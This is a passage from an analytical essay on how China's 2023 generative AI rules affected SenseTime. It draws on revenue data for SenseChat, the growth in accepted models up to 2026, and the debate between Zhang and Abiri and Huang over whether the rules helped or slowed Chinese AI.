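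The final rules added another reason by exempting services not offered to the public, though a tool used by a client's own customers probably isn't exempt. The legal scholars Abiri and Huang (2023) read the rules more broadly in *A Red Flag?*. They argue that "the public" in Chinese law can include companies, so a service for businesses would be covered if its users were not fixed in advance. They were discussing foreign providers, but the same reasoning would apply to SenseTime's API.

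SenseTime's accounts show no shift towards consumers after 31 August 2023, which suggests that the rules hadn't been the main thing keeping it from them. The customers it named for 2023 were telecom operators, banks, internet companies and universities, and by mid-2024 it reported that more than 3,000 leading companies were using its models and data centres. In the first half of 2024 it also launched a Cantonese SenseChat in Hong Kong, where the Interim Measures don't apply, and made it permanently free.

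Baidu faced the same rules as SenseTime and still pursued consumers with Ernie Bot. The rules delayed the public release of both Ernie Bot and SenseChat, but each company's existing business better explains which customers it pursued.

### The early-mover argument

When SenseChat opened to the public, Morningstar analyst Kai Wang said the approved companies had an early-mover advantage because they could fine-tune their products faster than competitors. Developers learn from users' questions where their models fail, and better models attract more users. Dawn (2023), which carried Wang's comment, also reported that Ernie Bot topped Apple's chart of free apps in China that day.

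SenseTime also said in its 2023 annual results that registration allowed it to "serve a broad range of public and enterprise customers". This describes what the company was permitted to do rather than what it earned. The claim is plausible for enterprise customers because some of them used SenseTime's models to reach the public. Several banks built customer service systems on SenseNova, and internet companies built chat apps for consumers. A registered model was presumably a safer choice for them, but SenseTime did not report how many contracts it won for that reason.

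### Revenue before and after acceptance

SenseTime's generative AI revenue grew 670.4% year on year in the first half of 2023, before SenseChat opened to the public. It was about RMB 291 million, or 20.3% of total revenue of RMB 1,433.1 million, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023*. The company reported generative AI revenue of RMB 1,183.7 million for the full year, so about RMB 893 million came in the second half.

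The two figures are based on slightly different definitions. The August announcement counted "Generative AI related revenue" across four older divisions, while the annual results report generative AI as its own segment. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2024* (2024) restates revenue for the first half of 2023 under the newer definition as RMB 295.5 million, which leaves about RMB 888 million for the second half. The change of definition therefore hardly matters.

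| Period | Generative AI revenue (RMB million) |
|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | About 38 (calculated from the growth rate) |
| Second half of 2022 | About 357 (calculated) |
| First half of 2023 | 295.5 |
| Second half of 2023 | About 888 (calculated) |
| First half of 2024 | 1,051.2 |

Revenue tripled from the first half of 2023 to the second, but it had also jumped in the second half of 2022, before SenseChat existed. SenseTime as a whole earned more in the second half of both years, so part of the rise was probably seasonal. Year-on-year growth slowed from 670.4% in the first half of 2023 to roughly 150% in the second, although the increase in revenue was larger in the second half, at about RMB 530 million compared with RMB 257 million.

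The bigger problem with crediting public access is that SenseTime defines the segment as training, fine-tuning and running models for customers. A company that rents SenseTime's processors to train its own model doesn't need SenseChat to be open to the public. By late August 2023, SenseTime had already counted more than 1,000 large models trained on its computing platform that year. It then expanded from about 30,000 GPUs to 45,000 by the time of its annual results and doubled its total computing power, which gave it far more capacity to sell.

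The accounts don't separate SenseChat's income from these sales. The closest figure is a "nearly 120-fold" increase in consumer usage of SenseNova, reported by SenseTime. The company gave no starting number or dates, so usage could still be small if it started with a few invited testers.

SenseTime's generative AI revenue grew by RMB 789 million in 2023, but its older AI business shrank by RMB 1,283 million, partly because the company was withdrawing from "smart city" systems for local governments. The resulting 10.6% fall in total revenue is therefore not evidence against an early-mover advantage.

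The best evidence for an early lead is an estimate by the research company IDC, cited by SenseTime, that ranked SenseTime second in China for large language model platforms and applications in 2023, with a 16% share. Early acceptance may have contributed to that position, but so may SenseTime's large stock of GPUs.

### How quickly competitors caught up

Acceptance was soon no longer rare. TechNode reported that a CAC vice minister put the number of accepted models at more than 180 in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 in March and April. The CAC's latest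 count is 1,245.

| Date | Accepted models or services |
|---|---|
| End of August 2023 | 8 |
| August 2024 | More than 180 |
| End of 2024 | 302 |
| End of 2025 | 748 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 |

These totals overstate the number of competitors, because one company can file several services and many of them have narrow uses. Still, within a year of SenseChat's launch, having a service accepted no longer set SenseTime apart.

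Acceptances also spread beyond Beijing and Shanghai, which together account for roughly half of the filed models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 200 in the capital, about 30% of the national total. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted 137 in Shanghai by the end of 2025, or about 18%.

Companies outside the first batch could still catch up. DeepSeek was not among the eight, yet SenseTime (2026) lists it with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT among the leading models it compares its own with.

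Results also varied widely within the first batch. TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* compares SenseTime with MiniMax, whose revenue grew 283.1% in the first half of 2026 while SenseTime's grew 23.4%. SenseTime had about 3.5 times MiniMax's revenue but only about 60% of its market value. Both companies were in the first batch, so early acceptance can't explain that gap.

### SenseTime and SenseChat in 2026

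SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports that generative AI brought in RMB 2,327.2 million, or 79.9% of the half-year's revenue of RMB 2,910.9 million. Generative AI revenue grew 28.2%, compared with 72.7% a year earlier.

The company also made its first profit since listing, RMB 617.3 million, largely because of investments. TMTPost found RMB 2,127 million of other gains, mainly from investments that rose in value and the sale of subsidiaries. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* reported that a rally in AI-related assets had helped cover operating losses. SenseTime lost RMB 385.9 million on its adjusted measure, which excludes some of these gains.

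Unpaid bills from older sales still weigh on SenseTime's finances. Caixin reported that customers had owed the company RMB 3.26 billion for more than three years, 46.3% of its receivables. In its 2023 accounts, SenseTime measured the age of these debts from the date it recorded the revenue. If it still does so, the debts come from sales made before SenseChat opened to the public.

SenseChat's standing is harder to measure. In its August 2026 results release, SenseTime promoted Raccoon for office work, Seko for making videos and a series of consumer assistants called Kapi. For the consumer market, it reported 45 million cumulative Kapi users but gave no separate figure for SenseChat. This suggests SenseChat is no longer SenseTime's main consumer product, but doesn't show how many people still use it.

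Even Kapi's total is modest for China, which had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). Cumulative totals also include people who tried a product once and left, and registrations can count the same person several times. Beijing's leading models, for example, together had 1.439 billion registered users, more than twice the number of people using generative AI nationwide.

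SenseTime has built a large generative AI business, but its results contain little evidence that early public access made SenseChat a leading consumer chatbot.

### Whether the rules helped or slowed Chinese AI

Zhang argues that the Interim Measures enable the industry partly through the signal they send. Investors and officials can learn from a law what the government wants, even if nobody enforces it strictly. In China, she argues, this signal is more credible than an ordinary policy statement because ministries with different aims have to agree on a law's text.

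She gives the example of the offshore structures that Chinese internet companies use to raise foreign capital. A 2015 draft law proposed tighter controls on them, but the final 2019 law left these out, and many investors took this as a sign that the government would tolerate the structures.

Zhang also thinks the government had little reason to regulate AI companies harshly. It invests in them and buys their products, and in 2023 it was trying to revive a weak economy while the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. She predicted that lenient rules might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but could make regulators too slow to prevent serious accidents.

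Abiri and Huang interpret the same rules as intended to slow companies down. They argue that Chinese law often judges "effective measures" by the result, and that the Measures do not exempt providers that took reasonable care. A company that can be punished for a bad answer despite its precautions has good reason to release products slowly.

They thought regulators accepted this slowdown to protect political stability, and they expected it to give other countries time to design their own rules and to ease an international race to build AI with too little care.

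Both sides agree that the government wants tight control of information and that the final text was softer than the draft. Their disagreement depends largely on how officials apply the rules. Judging companies by results is harsh if officials punish every bad answer, but much milder if they let companies correct the model and try again. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described the milder approach in tests before launch, but said less about penalties once a chatbot is open to the public.

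Later evidence suggests that the predicted slowdown did not happen, at least in deployment. SenseChat went from its first demonstration to public launch in less than five months. The number of generative AI users in China rose 141.7% in 2025, according to Cao. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. Growth might still have been faster without the rules.

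Abiri and Huang were more accurate about continuing caution. Regulators kept adding rules, though this did not prevent rapid deployment. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by three Han Kun lawyers, covers the rules up to new measures on AI services that imitate human interaction.

Zhang's view of the rules as friendly to industry fits this record better, but that doesn't prove the rules caused the growth. Better and cheaper models could have produced much of it, as could protection from foreign competition. Abiri and Huang also expected the rules to provide such protection, since foreign providers might leave rather than comply. User numbers in China don't show an advantage over American or European companies. These figures don't test Zhang's warning about slow regulators either, because it concerns accidents that may be rare but severe.
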